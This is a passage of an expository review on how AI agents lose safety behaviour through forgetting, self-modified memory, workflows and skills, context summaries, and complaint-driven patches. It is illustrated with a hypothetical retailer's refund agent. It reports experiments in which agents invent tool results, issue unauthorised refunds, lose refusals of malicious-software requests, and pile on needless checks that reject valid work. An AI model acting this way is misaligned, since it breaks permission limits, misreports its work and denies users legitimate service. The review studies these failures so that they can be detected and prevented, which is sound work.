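The 2026 experiment compared eight algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard method that keeps each policy update small and ignores cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) searches for updates that increase reward while keeping the predicted cost below the limit. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID instead adjust a penalty on cost according to how far the agent exceeds the limit. Two other algorithms address forgetting but not safety. One is PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier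 tasks, and the other is PPO with replay. The last two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are designed to address both forgetting and safety.

### How cost enters Safe EWC

Despite its name, Safe EWC leaves the consolidation penalty unchanged and subtracts the cost from the reward:

new reward = r − βC, with β = 5

Safety violations then affect consolidation indirectly. The agent learns a policy that earns reward without many violations, and the algorithm then estimates each weight's importance from that policy's final episode. If the policy was safe, the penalty helps preserve safe behaviour, but it gives safety no priority over the policy's other behaviour.

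The half-cheetah's reward is roughly its speed, minus a small penalty for large movements. Running at the speed limit gives a reward of about 3.2 per step, so with β = 5, breaking the limit increases the reward only above about 8.2 metres per second.

CF-EWC includes cost in the consolidation step. It estimates importance as EWC does, but divides each step's contribution by 1 + c, where c is the step's cost. Costly steps therefore count for less, and the weights behind them are freer to change. But nothing trains those weights towards safer behaviour, and the agent is still rewarded for speed. In the running tasks the cost is either 0 or 1, so a violation only halves a step's influence. CF-EWC's violations stayed close to those of ordinary EWC.

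Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of the reward. The results matched those of PPO with EWC to every reported digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but it may have had no effect. A cost recorded in past data does not depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

### Reward, forgetting and violations

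The next table gives averages over tasks and five random seeds. Total cost is the sum of violations during training divided by the number of visits to each task. Forgetting is the fall in reward between the end of one visit and the start of the next, relative to the agent's gain from training. For the arm, forgetting is based on success rate instead of reward.

| Algorithm | Half-cheetah: final reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Total cost |
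|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
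| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

EWC alone hardly improved safety on the half-cheetah, because it preserved a policy that ran too fast, and it did not reduce average forgetting there either. Replay had few safety violations, mainly because the robot trained with it barely learned to run. Replay also ran out of memory on the arm.

Coursey and colleagues describe a tension between safety and remembering. Their evidence comes mainly from CPO, which forgot more than twice as much as PPO on the half-cheetah. CPPO-PID also controls cost, yet it forgot no more than PPO. CPO has a different underlying algorithm from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

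Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on the half-cheetah, but its lead over CPO is uncertain because its cost varied widely between seeds and averaged 359 with the front leg missing, compared with 39 for CPO. Its advantage was clearer on the ant, where its cost was 312, compared with 886 for CPO and 11,062 for PPO with EWC, and its final reward was about the same as CPO's.

On the arm, Safe EWC was much less useful. With the same β of 5, a toppled mug takes 450 points off the reward at every step, which may have made the arm less likely to reach past it. The limit for the other cautious algorithms may have been too strict. Coursey and colleagues set it at 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable, but in the constrained problem the limit applies to the total over an episode, so a toppled mug would exceed it in one step.

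### Violations at each change of task

Coursey and colleagues report that violations rose at the start of each task for all methods, although the safety limits had not changed. Their main plot of this effect compares PPO with EWC, CPO and Safe EWC. Safe EWC's violations generally declined during training. In the 2025 version, it broke the speed limit less often than CPO by the fourth visit to the intact half-cheetah.

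To investigate the rise, the researchers looked at the arm's switch from the faucet to the button. CPO's cost jumped at the first switch and again when the sequence repeated. They suggest the change in dynamics triggered the first jump, and conclude from the second that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes.

The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting. CPO had never pushed the button before, and an unpractised movement could easily hit the mug. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) explains that violations can cluster just after a change because the agent keeps acting on its old policy until it has adapted. Learning can also cause violations, since a method that improves the final policy does not guarantee safe behaviour while the agent is learning (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*,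 2026).

The second jump is more consistent with forgetting, because CPO had already learned to push the button and had since trained on the drawer and the faucet. But the forgetting measure covers only reward or success, not cost. A direct test would compare the cost at the end of the first visit to the button task with the cost on returning to it, before any new training.

Safe EWC showed no such jump in this follow-up. Coursey and colleagues say that it maintained its safety constraints, though they acknowledge that it probably put safety ahead of the task. But on the button task, Safe EWC's total cost averaged 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388, and it succeeded in only 39% of attempts, while CPO always succeeded. The costs varied greatly between seeds, but the absence of a jump at the switch clearly did not mean fewer violations overall.

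### Testing the old limit after an update

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured forgotten safety directly by retesting an updated policy on its old task. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes. The researchers trained it on one map, updated it on a second with the holes in different places, and then tested it on the first again. The input identified the map, so the agent could in principle have kept both behaviours, just as a refund agent could apply different limits if it knew the customer type.

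| Training on the new map | Old map: dangerous squares with a safe choice | Old map: safe trips | New map: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After ordinary training, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the squares where a wrong move could be fatal, but only 10% of its trips were safe. One bad choice on the usual route is enough to make a trip unsafe. A company could likewise overestimate an agent's safety if its approval test gives every type of case equal weight and the agent fails on the type that customers bring most often.

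SafeAdapt calculates a range for each weight within which the agent provably makes a safe choice in every dangerous square. After each training step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the edge. The guarantee requires an agent that always takes its top choice and a complete list of dangerous situations. Nobody could write such a list for a refund agent, because its conversations can vary endlessly. The guarantee is also harder to obtain in deeper networks, where the calculated ranges tend to be narrower.

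A filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out makes it unnecessary to protect the weights. Tomashevskiy's runtime filter sets a threshold by dividing the remaining cost allowance by the number of steps left, lowers it in dense traffic, and replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds it. In four driving simulations, Tomashevskiy found that the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7% without changing the trained policy. Anisimov and colleagues warn that such filters can hide forgetting. A company that uses one should therefore record the actions it blocks, since a rising number may be the only sign that the agent has stopped following the limit by itself.

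### From robots to software agents

These simulations record safety violations directly, so researchers don't need an automatic judge to decide whether a robot exceeded its speed limit. They also return to earlier conditions several times, which lets researchers distinguish a lasting loss from a brief one. The retailer could copy both features by counting unapproved household refunds in its payment log and repeating the same tests immediately after every update.

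Known change points are harder to reproduce in deployment. Coursey and colleagues told their algorithms when each task changed, but Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, note that this information is often unavailable in practice. The retailer knows when it installs a patch, but it may not notice when customers begin to phrase their requests differently.

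The robots also learned from scratch with small networks, and they could detect the limit only through the cost signal. A language model starts with extensive training and has the $500 rule in its instructions, so a new tool may disrupt its behaviour much less than a missing leg disrupts a robot's. However, the retailer's rule is stricter because every unapproved refund above $500 breaks it, while Coursey and colleagues treat safety as a soft constraint that allows some violations.

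The robots also kept training after each change, which gave them a chance to correct their violations. Most deployed agents, however, run on fixed weights between updates, so a refund agent that starts skipping approval after a patch could continue until someone notices and changes the agent.

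## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own instructions, skills and memory

An agent whose weights stay fixed can still change, because many harnesses let it write to its own files. It may save notes on past cases, add procedures to a skill library or revise its workflow after a failure. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such changes can make an agent lose behaviour it had before.

A loss of this kind can have several causes. New entries may overwrite or displace the text that held an earlier ability, which is forgetting even though the model's weights haven't changed. The agent may have learned a bad lesson because feedback rewarded the wrong action. Or other text may have crowded out a rule, either by pushing it out of what the model reads or by outweighing it there. An operator can restore an overwritten skill from a backup, but a bad lesson will return as long as the same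 feedback rewards it. For a crowded-out rule, the operator has to put it in a part of the text where nothing can displace it.

### Repairs that made a workflow too strict

Yu and colleagues ran separate experiments on workflow, skills, weights and memory. The workflow experiment used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They started with a workflow built for simple tasks and used a program called EvoAgentX to adapt it to complex ones, which needed about twice as many tool calls. In each of up to three rounds, a language model read the failed attempts and rewrote the workflow's steps and prompts.

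The rewriting model often added steps to validate intermediate results. Each addition was a reasonable response to a failure, since one malformed result can make a long task fail. But together the additions made the workflow too strict. It rejected valid but slightly unusual actions, then fell back on a cautious default or ended a conversation that could still have succeeded. Similarly, a retailer could add a check on order numbers after one mistyped number, and the check could then reject genuine orders from an older system.

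In a parallel run, the rewriting model also had to preserve some features of the original workflow, such as its main objectives and its limits on output. With GPT-5.1, the resulting workflow solved 52.8% of the simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for the workflow that evolved freely. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, the figures were 55.7% and 46.8%.

These percentages compare two workflows after both had evolved, so they show that preservation helped but not how much the unprotected workflow's performance had dropped. They are also averages across three domains with only 68 simple tasks in total, and the researchers evaluated each workflow once. With GPT-5.1, the workflow with preservation solved 35 tasks and the unprotected one solved 27. With GPT-5 nano, they solved 36 and 31.

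Preserving the old workflow also raised success on unseen complex tasks, from 23.9% to 33.4% with GPT-5.1. If the extra checks had helped complex tasks at the expense of simple ones, preservation should have lowered success on complex tasks. The rewriting model had learned from only a fifth of the complex tasks, so it may have fitted its repairs too closely to those failures. Part of the damage therefore seems to come from the model having learned to add too many checks.

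### Full skill stores and competing memories

In the skill experiment, an agent worked through algebra, geometry and number theory problems in turn, and a language model turned the agent's failures into skills, which are short written procedures. One such procedure was to find a polygon's area by dividing it into triangles. The store held at most 30 skills and removed the least-used one when it was full. Once the agent moved on to number theory, it used its geometry skills less often, and new skills gradually replaced them.

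The preserving version merged similar skills to save space and protected those that had often been useful. The table shows how preservation affected performance on earlier tasks in all four experiments.

| What changed | Model | Test on earlier tasks | Without preservation | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | GPT-5.1 | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow | GPT-5 nano | Simple customer-service tasks | 46.8% | 55.7% |
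| Skills | GPT-5 nano | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills | GPT-4o mini | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights | Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | Llama3.2-3B | Anatomy | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Average of GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini | Three topics in mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

Outside the workflow experiment, the gains on these tests were below two points, and preventing forgetting may not account for all of them. Preserving skills helped most in number theory, by 2.4 and 2.6 points, even though the agent had just learned that subject and had not yet moved on to another. Merging may have produced a better set of skills, or the surviving algebra skills may have helped with number theory. Still, the unprotected agent's accuracy on algebra declined as it moved through the later subjects, as would be expected if evicting skills caused forgetting.

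Evicting the least-used skill is a bad policy when that skill enforces a permission boundary. If the refund agent kept its approval procedure as a skill, it would need that skill in about one request in a hundred. The store would probably evict it before the procedures for late parcels and wrong sizes, which the agent uses every day.

In the memory experiment, an agent with a fixed model built up notes on three mathematical topics, then updated them while it worked on geometry. Its average accuracy on the earlier topics fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the harness protected notes that had repeatedly proved reliable, accuracy fell only to 83.3%. With 200 test problems per topic, the unprotected loss is about four or five problems in each. The agent forgot without any change to the model's weights, but the loss was small and the result comes from a single random seed.

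### Memories that should change

Both forms of preservation favour entries with a long record of success. That works in mathematics, where the method for finding a triangle's area stays correct, but a company's rules change, and an obsolete rule can have a longer record of success than its replacement.

Suppose the refund agent has a note that any refund above $500 needs approval, and following it has been correct in 400 business cases. The retailer then raises the limit for business buyers to $2,000. A memory that protects entries by their past success would keep the old note and treat the new one as poorly supported. A memory that only adds entries would keep both, and the model might retrieve either. A memory that always prefers the newest entry would apply the new limit, but it could also let a carelessly written note about one business refund displace the $500 rule for household buyers.

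This is the stability-plasticity trade-off again, but it is easier to manage here because people can read the notes. The retailer can mark the old rule as replaced for business buyers and keep it in force for households. But someone has to know which notes the new rule affects, including any that mention the old limit only in passing.

### Experience that weakened refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined how self-improvement affects agents' safety. Several of their experiments used the same 160 requests to write malicious software, so the effects of different kinds of change can be roughly compared.

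One of these experiments used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent spent three rounds fixing bugs from real software projects and saved the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software before this experience and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

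| Agent | What changed | Malicious requests refused before | After | Useful task | Success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory of past bug fixes | 99.4% | 54.4% | Fixing bugs | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | Short programming problems | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Weights, through self-training | 31.3% | 0.6% | Competition programming | 19.9% | 31.7% |

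Judged by its useful work, every one of these changes would have looked like an improvement.

The coding agent still knew how to refuse. Its weights never changed, and the earlier test was run without the saved material, so deleting that material would bring the refusals back. The agent most likely refused less because a prompt full of completed coding tasks outweighed its tendency to refuse. Notes on bug fixes are unlikely to have taught it to approve of malicious software.

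The new prompt was longer and also included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use their strategies, so the experiment does not show which part of the prompt caused the drop in refusals. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat the memories only as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, and the agent fixed just as many bugs. The wording therefore affected refusals, but most of the loss remained.

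Memory can also make an agent more likely to finish a task it should abandon. In another test, the researchers gave agents 30 tasks that required a broken tool. Qwen3-Coder invented a result in 19 cases without memory and in 22 with a store of about 1,300 past plans. GPT-4.1's count rose from 18 to 21. Three extra cases are too few to prove much, but the increase appeared in both models.

### A workflow that selects against caution

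The workflow in the second row of the table lost most of its refusals because of a selection step added during optimisation. An optimisation program called AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of revision, the chosen workflow wrote three answers independently and had the model select one. Shao and colleagues found that the model could select a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. In one case, it selected code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

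A short calculation shows how much damage selection alone could do. The single-step version refused 36.3% of the requests. If three attempts refused independently and the selector always preferred an answer containing code, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. Repeated attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the close match may be partly luck. But the refusal rate could have collapsed in this way even if the model was as cautious on each attempt as before.

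The refund agent could suffer a similar loss. Suppose it asks for approval in 98% of large household cases, and the retailer starts running it three times per case and choosing the answer that resolves most of the customer's problem. That rule would favour a payment over a request for approval. If the attempts were independent, at least one would propose an unauthorised payment in 5.9% of cases, so the breach rate would almost triple from 2%.

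Adding a safety instruction to the selection step only raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. The refund agent's workflow would need a different selection rule, under which any request for approval stops the payment.

### Self-training and an incomplete repair

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that retrain their own weights. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, generates progressively harder practice tasks and learns from its failures. Training raised its success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points in five office, media and programming applications.

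After training, the agent's rate of unsafe completions on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The original agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, while the trained agent followed those instructions and clicked on the sites. A more capable agent completes more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, which could explain part of the rise. But a separate measure of whether the agent intended the unsafe action also worsened in most categories. The lost refusals are the clearest sign that training made the agent less cautious. This is forgetting in the strict sense because training changed the model's weights.

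In the third row of the table, a model called Absolute Zero invented its own programming problems, none of them harmful, and learned from solving them through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the same starting model directly on the correct solutions. The starting model's rate of safe answers on HarmBench was 70.5%. It fell to 63.5% after reinforcement learning and to 52.25% after direct training on the solutions. This agrees with the earlier finding that supervised training tends to cause more forgetting, even when a model trains on its own correct answers.

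Later safety training repaired some of the damage in another version of Absolute Zero. Self-training had lowered that model's rate of safe answers on 400 test requests from 64.0% to 59.5%, and training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised it to 62.75%. The repaired model still gave five fewer safe answers than it had before self-training, but that gap is too small to show that a full repair is impossible. The researchers did not try this repair on SEAgent or on the coding agent with the saved memories.

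### An agent that learned to give refunds

Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the refund example. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory contained three past actions that had scored well and three that had scored badly. In one service case, refunds had earned high satisfaction scores and explanations of company policy had earned low ones. When a customer asked only about the exchange policy, the agent offered a refund.

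Without these memories, none of the seven models tested took an unsafe action. With them, the number of unsafe responses an automatic judge counted in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human judges largely agreed. In the service cases, every model failed at least eight times out of ten.

The agents had learned a bad lesson from feedback that measured satisfaction but not the cost to the company, and they had done so without forgetting anything. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment shows that skewed experience can mislead an agent, but not how often ordinary work would produce such experience.

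In a longer simulation, the memory developed by itself as an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour stayed stable until the test at round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

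The self-trained models, by contrast, lost safety gradually over 200 training steps. A company can track a gradual decline with regular tests, but one misleading memory can change an agent's behaviour between two tests. The retailer could reduce this risk by scoring an unauthorised refund as a failure before the case enters memory, even if the customer was pleased.

The models resisted misleading memories better in some medical and financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sent a user with a gunshot wound to hospital although its memory favoured reassurance, and it refused to help steal a grandmother's savings. Safety training teaches models to recognise dangers like these, but it does not teach them a particular shop's refund limits.

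### Newer models and a result in the other direction

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory test on 11 newer models. In customer service, no model had an unsafe rate above 10% without the misleading memories, but ten failed in 90% to 100% of cases with them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never failed in any of the four fields.

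The effect was harder to interpret in sales, where those ten models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without the memories. An added warning helped some models in sales but did little in service, where their unsafe rates remained between 70% and 100%. In sales, two models' unsafe rates rose from 80% to 100% when the warning was added. Each rate is based on only ten cases.

The two studies come from the same laboratory and share some authors, so the newer one is not an independent replication. Any weakness in the original cases would affect both studies. The newer study also leaves out the test in which the coding agent lost its refusals.

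Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents write tools and later reuse them in sensitive situations. Between 24% and 56% of cases ended unsafely, compared with none before the agents began to store tools. Because an agent without stored tools cannot misuse one, the comparison shows a risk that comes with the new ability, not that the agents lost any earlier caution.

Their last experiment showed that self-modification can leave an agent safer. They let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could edit the file that held their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested the models on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The number of successful attacks fell by one to six for every model.

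The forum was an unusually good place to learn caution, because 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. The refund agent, by contrast, had learned from customers who rewarded it for making payments. Both agents picked up what they were exposed to, so an operator needs to control what an agent can learn from as well as which files it can edit.

### How a summary removes a rule

An agent can also lose a rule during a single task through context loss, when the rule drops out of the text the model is working from. Many harnesses compact a long conversation when it fills about 90% to 95% of the available space. Some delete old tool outputs, which leaves the user's instructions in place. More often, the harness has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary alone.

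A progress summary naturally covers the goal, the finished work and the next step. A rule that has not come up for several hours can easily look irrelevant, especially if the agent has obeyed it and so had nothing to report about it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in long programming tasks. Agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules, which appeared only in the opening message. They could not copy the original, use the internet, or submit something that merely wrapped or derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two by the tenth.

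Task scores showed little sign of a problem. The researchers made the agents summarise at different points, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for the two models that could read a million tokens and had used the summaries regularly. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with early summaries on one of the three benchmarks.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's ability to recover its code, which remains on disk, by reading the files again. The rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, a category that includes permission boundaries, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

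### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent may still follow a rule that a summary has dropped, since it may never face the forbidden choice or may avoid it anyway. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models broke a rule after a summary. Seven models each received a rule, did some unrelated work and then faced a request to do something the rule forbade. With the full conversation available, no model broke the rule. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% to 59% across models.

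Like the agents with misleading memories, these models kept their general caution better than the company's own rules. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that only one organisation might have, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses, but by only 6 points for rules that safety training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations of a ban on purchases above $100, the closest match to the refund limit, rose by 43 points.

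Further tests show that the missing rule caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke a rule when it read a long conversation of 5,900 tokens in full. When it read a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of cases, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero. Because the model still obeyed the rule when it was in the summary, the violations came from the rule being crowded out of the context rather than from forgetting.

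The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The retailer could therefore weaken its approval rule by switching to a cheaper model for summaries, even if it left the agent's main model and instructions unchanged. A test of the new summaries would have to check that they still include the rule.

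Chen used short conversations and deliberately tight summaries, so the 30% figure may overstate the risk in many real systems. The violation rate was 7% when summaries were limited to 300 words and 28% when they were limited to 15. But long tasks involve many summaries, and in the programming experiment, losses accumulated.

An operator who knows which rules to protect can prevent these violations with little effort. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness preserves. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from saved memory. Putting the rule back after every summary also reduced violations to zero and took about 47 tokens. The retailer's $500 limit can easily go in the system message. A supervisor's instruction in the middle of a conversation, such as "no more refunds to this customer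 today", is much easier to lose.

### Rules that the model can still read

An agent may not follow a rule even when the rule is still in its context. Wang and colleagues distinguish between rules that the harness has cut or lost in summarising and rules that are still present but no longer influence the agent. In one example of the second kind, a shopping agent filtered a website for new products but, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the basket. In another, an agent deleted a system file although the instruction not to modify such files was still in its context.

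One study analysed failures in more than 3,100 recorded attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Cut rules, ignored rules and false assumptions made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest were planning mistakes, misread instructions and similar errors, so lost rules explain only a minority of failed long tasks. But the analysis covers only failed attempts, so it would miss an unauthorised refund that counted as a success.

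The retailer can tell these cases apart if it stores the exact text the model read before each payment. If the approval rule is missing from that text, a summary or a deletion removed it. If the rule is there, an engineer can rerun the case without the saved memories. If the agent then asks for approval, the memories had outweighed the rule, and the engineer can look for the ones responsible. If it still pays without asking, the engineer can shorten the conversation or move the rule closer to the end, then compare the current weights with the previous ones.

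## Tests of patching: fixing one failure at a time, with and without a gate

Most patches respond to a failure that somebody noticed, and people notice some failures far more often than others. Customers will complain when the refund agent wrongly delays a refund, but they have no reason to complain when it wrongly pays them $900 at once. Patches that respond to visible failures therefore tend to loosen limits, even if each one is a sensible answer to a complaint.

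### Why complaints point in one direction

Suppose the retailer has just raised the approval limit to $2,000 for business buyers. A supervisor sees every refund that the agent holds for approval, while staff audit a random 5% of the refunds it pays. In one week, with invented figures, the agent makes these mistakes:

| Refund | Requests | Correct action | Agent's mistakes | Mistakes staff see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
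| Business, $500 to $2,000 | 200 | Pay | Holds 40 | 40 |
| Household, $500 to $2,000 | 90 | Hold for approval | Pays 4 | 0.2 on average |
| Household, above $2,000 | 10 | Hold for approval | None | None |

Either of two patches would end the unnecessary holds. The narrow one tells the agent to issue refunds of up to $2,000 to business buyers without asking for approval. The broad one drops the approval step for every refund up to $2,000.

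| Patch | Wrongly held | Wrongly paid | All mistakes | Mistakes staff see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 44 | 40.2 |
| Narrow | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Broad | 0 | 90 | 90 | 4.5 |

The broad patch more than doubles the number of mistakes, but the number staff see falls by almost 90%. A patch that removes F unnecessary holds and adds M unauthorised payments looks like an improvement whenever F > aM, where a is the share of payments that staff audit. If staff audit 5% of payments, a patch can add almost 20 unauthorised payments for every unnecessary hold it removes and still seem to help.

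Staff could count each wrongful payment in the audit 20 times to correct for this, but the estimate would be erratic. If the agent makes four wrongful payments in a week, a 5% audit misses all of them about 81% of the time. Auditing every household payment above $500 would be more reliable, and the retailer can list those from its payment log.

The retailer also has evidence against the broad patch before deploying it. Last week the agent correctly held 96 household refunds, and a supervisor reviewed each one. A team that studies only mistakes will ignore those cases, but running the patch on them would immediately show the damage.

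Fixing visible failures can tighten limits as well as loosen them. The customer-service workflow became too strict after repeated repairs because those repairs responded to errors that extra checks might have caught.

### A simulation of credit screening

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated this imbalance in a system that screens alerts for lenders. The system should flag an alert when a name matches a relevant record, such as an official designation or negative press coverage, and the ownership stake involved is at least 25%. Analysts review every flag, so they find every false alarm. They audit only 5% of the alerts the system clears, so they don't find most of the ones it should have flagged.

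Partway through a stream of 23,000 alerts, the correct interpretation of the rule changes. The ownership threshold rises, some kinds of match stop counting, or the threshold starts to apply to the effective stake along a chain of companies. (Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second.) Each change makes the old harness flag too much. A program then proposes edits, such as raising the threshold or counting one fewer kind of match. The experiment covered three kinds of change at three levels of severity, with ten random seeds for each combination, for 90 runs in total.

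The simulation used no language model. The agent was a fixed rule whose decisions were reversed at random 2% of the time, and the program that proposed edits picked them at random from a list that included the correct one. The simulation therefore tested how well a system selects patches, not whether an AI model can invent good ones.

In one version, every edit had to pass a test, called an admission gate, before deployment. In the other, the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 alerts.

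| Result over 90 runs | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on held-out past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The ungated system did worst when some kinds of match stopped counting. At medium severity, its false-alarm rate fell to 2.0%, the same as under the correct rule, but it missed an average of 79.7% of the alerts it should have flagged. The gated system missed 1.8%. During the adaptation period, the ungated system made more errors than an unpatched one. When the ownership threshold rose, the ungated system missed only 1.9% to 3.1% of the alerts it should have flagged, because loosening the screen was then the correct repair.

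The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate tested changes on half of the past cases and the audit used the other half, but the same rule labeled both, so a change that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The missed-flag rates are more informative because they come from later alerts.

The comparison also varies both the gate and the labels. The gated system had correct labels for every past case, while the ungated one had only the errors analysts could see, so much of the benefit may come from the labels. A gate that tested patches only against complaints would have the same bias as the complaints.

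### What the gate checks

The gate compares the current harness h with a proposed harness h′ on past cases. Suppose the proposal is meant to reduce false alarms. Then n is the number of cases in which a false alarm is possible, b is the number of false alarms that h raises and h′ avoids, and c is the number of new ones that h′ adds. The estimated improvement g and its variance v are:

g = (b − c)/n

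v = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³

The gate admits h′ only if both of these conditions hold:

g − 1.96√v > 0

|{x ∈ C : h′(x) ≠ y(x)}| / |C| ≤ 0.005

Here C is the set of cases that the current harness h handles correctly, and y(x) is the correct answer to case x. The first condition requires the targeted error to fall by more than chance would readily explain. The second allows the patch to break at most 0.5% of the cases in C.

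One rejected proposal shows why the gate needs to check both the improvement from a patch and the correct cases it would break. After the rule switched to effective stakes, most of the visible errors in one run were false alarms about official designations, so the program proposed to stop counting designations as matches. Among 4,561 cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9). But it would have broken 864 of the 6,696 cases that the harness handled correctly, or 12.9%. A check on the effective stake later passed the gate, cutting false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and breaking only 21 cases.

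The second condition would protect the refund agent less well, because it averages over all cases. If large household refunds make up 1% of the cases the agent handles correctly, a patch could make it skip approval in half of them and stay within the 0.5% tolerance. In the credit simulation, missing half of the required flags would exceed the tolerance, because about a quarter to a half of the later alerts needed a flag. The separate test set for the approval rule would therefore need its own tolerance.

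Small losses can also build up over a series of patches. Once a patch breaks a case, that case is no longer in C, so the second condition no longer covers it. Ten patches could each stay within the tolerance and together break almost 5% of the original successes. The retailer could prevent this by comparing each new version with the best earlier score on the approval rule, as the standard measure of forgetting does.

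### When the correct answer changes

A gate that protects past behaviour can also block a legitimate rule change. In another version of the simulation, Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases after the rule had changed. The gate then rejected all 8,490 proposals. It rejected even the 470 that were exactly the correct harness, because every correct adaptation counted as a regression under the old labels.

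The remedy is to relabel past cases by applying the new rule to the facts on record. The retailer can do this for a $900 business refund if it stored the amount and the type of customer. If it kept only the conversation and the old answer, an employee may have to look up each buyer.

A person still has to write the new rule correctly, since the gate treats the new labels as correct. If an employee enters a $2,000 limit for everyone by mistake, the gate will reject patches that preserve the household limit and accept patches that remove it. But a short written rule is easier to review than thousands of separate labels.

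Even with correct labels, a fixed tolerance can block the right fix. In the most severe version of the effective-stake change, the gate rejected the correct harness 24 times, and only five of the ten runs recovered. The cause was noise, which the simulation adds by applying the same random reversals to both versions. If the old rule is wrong in 20% of cases, the reversals make it right by accident in 0.4% of all cases, and the correct rule gets those cases wrong. Those cases are about 0.5% of the old harness's successes, which is the whole tolerance.

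Doubling the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% let all ten runs recover. The gate admitted no harmful changes at either tolerance, so the simulation does not measure how much risk a looser tolerance adds.

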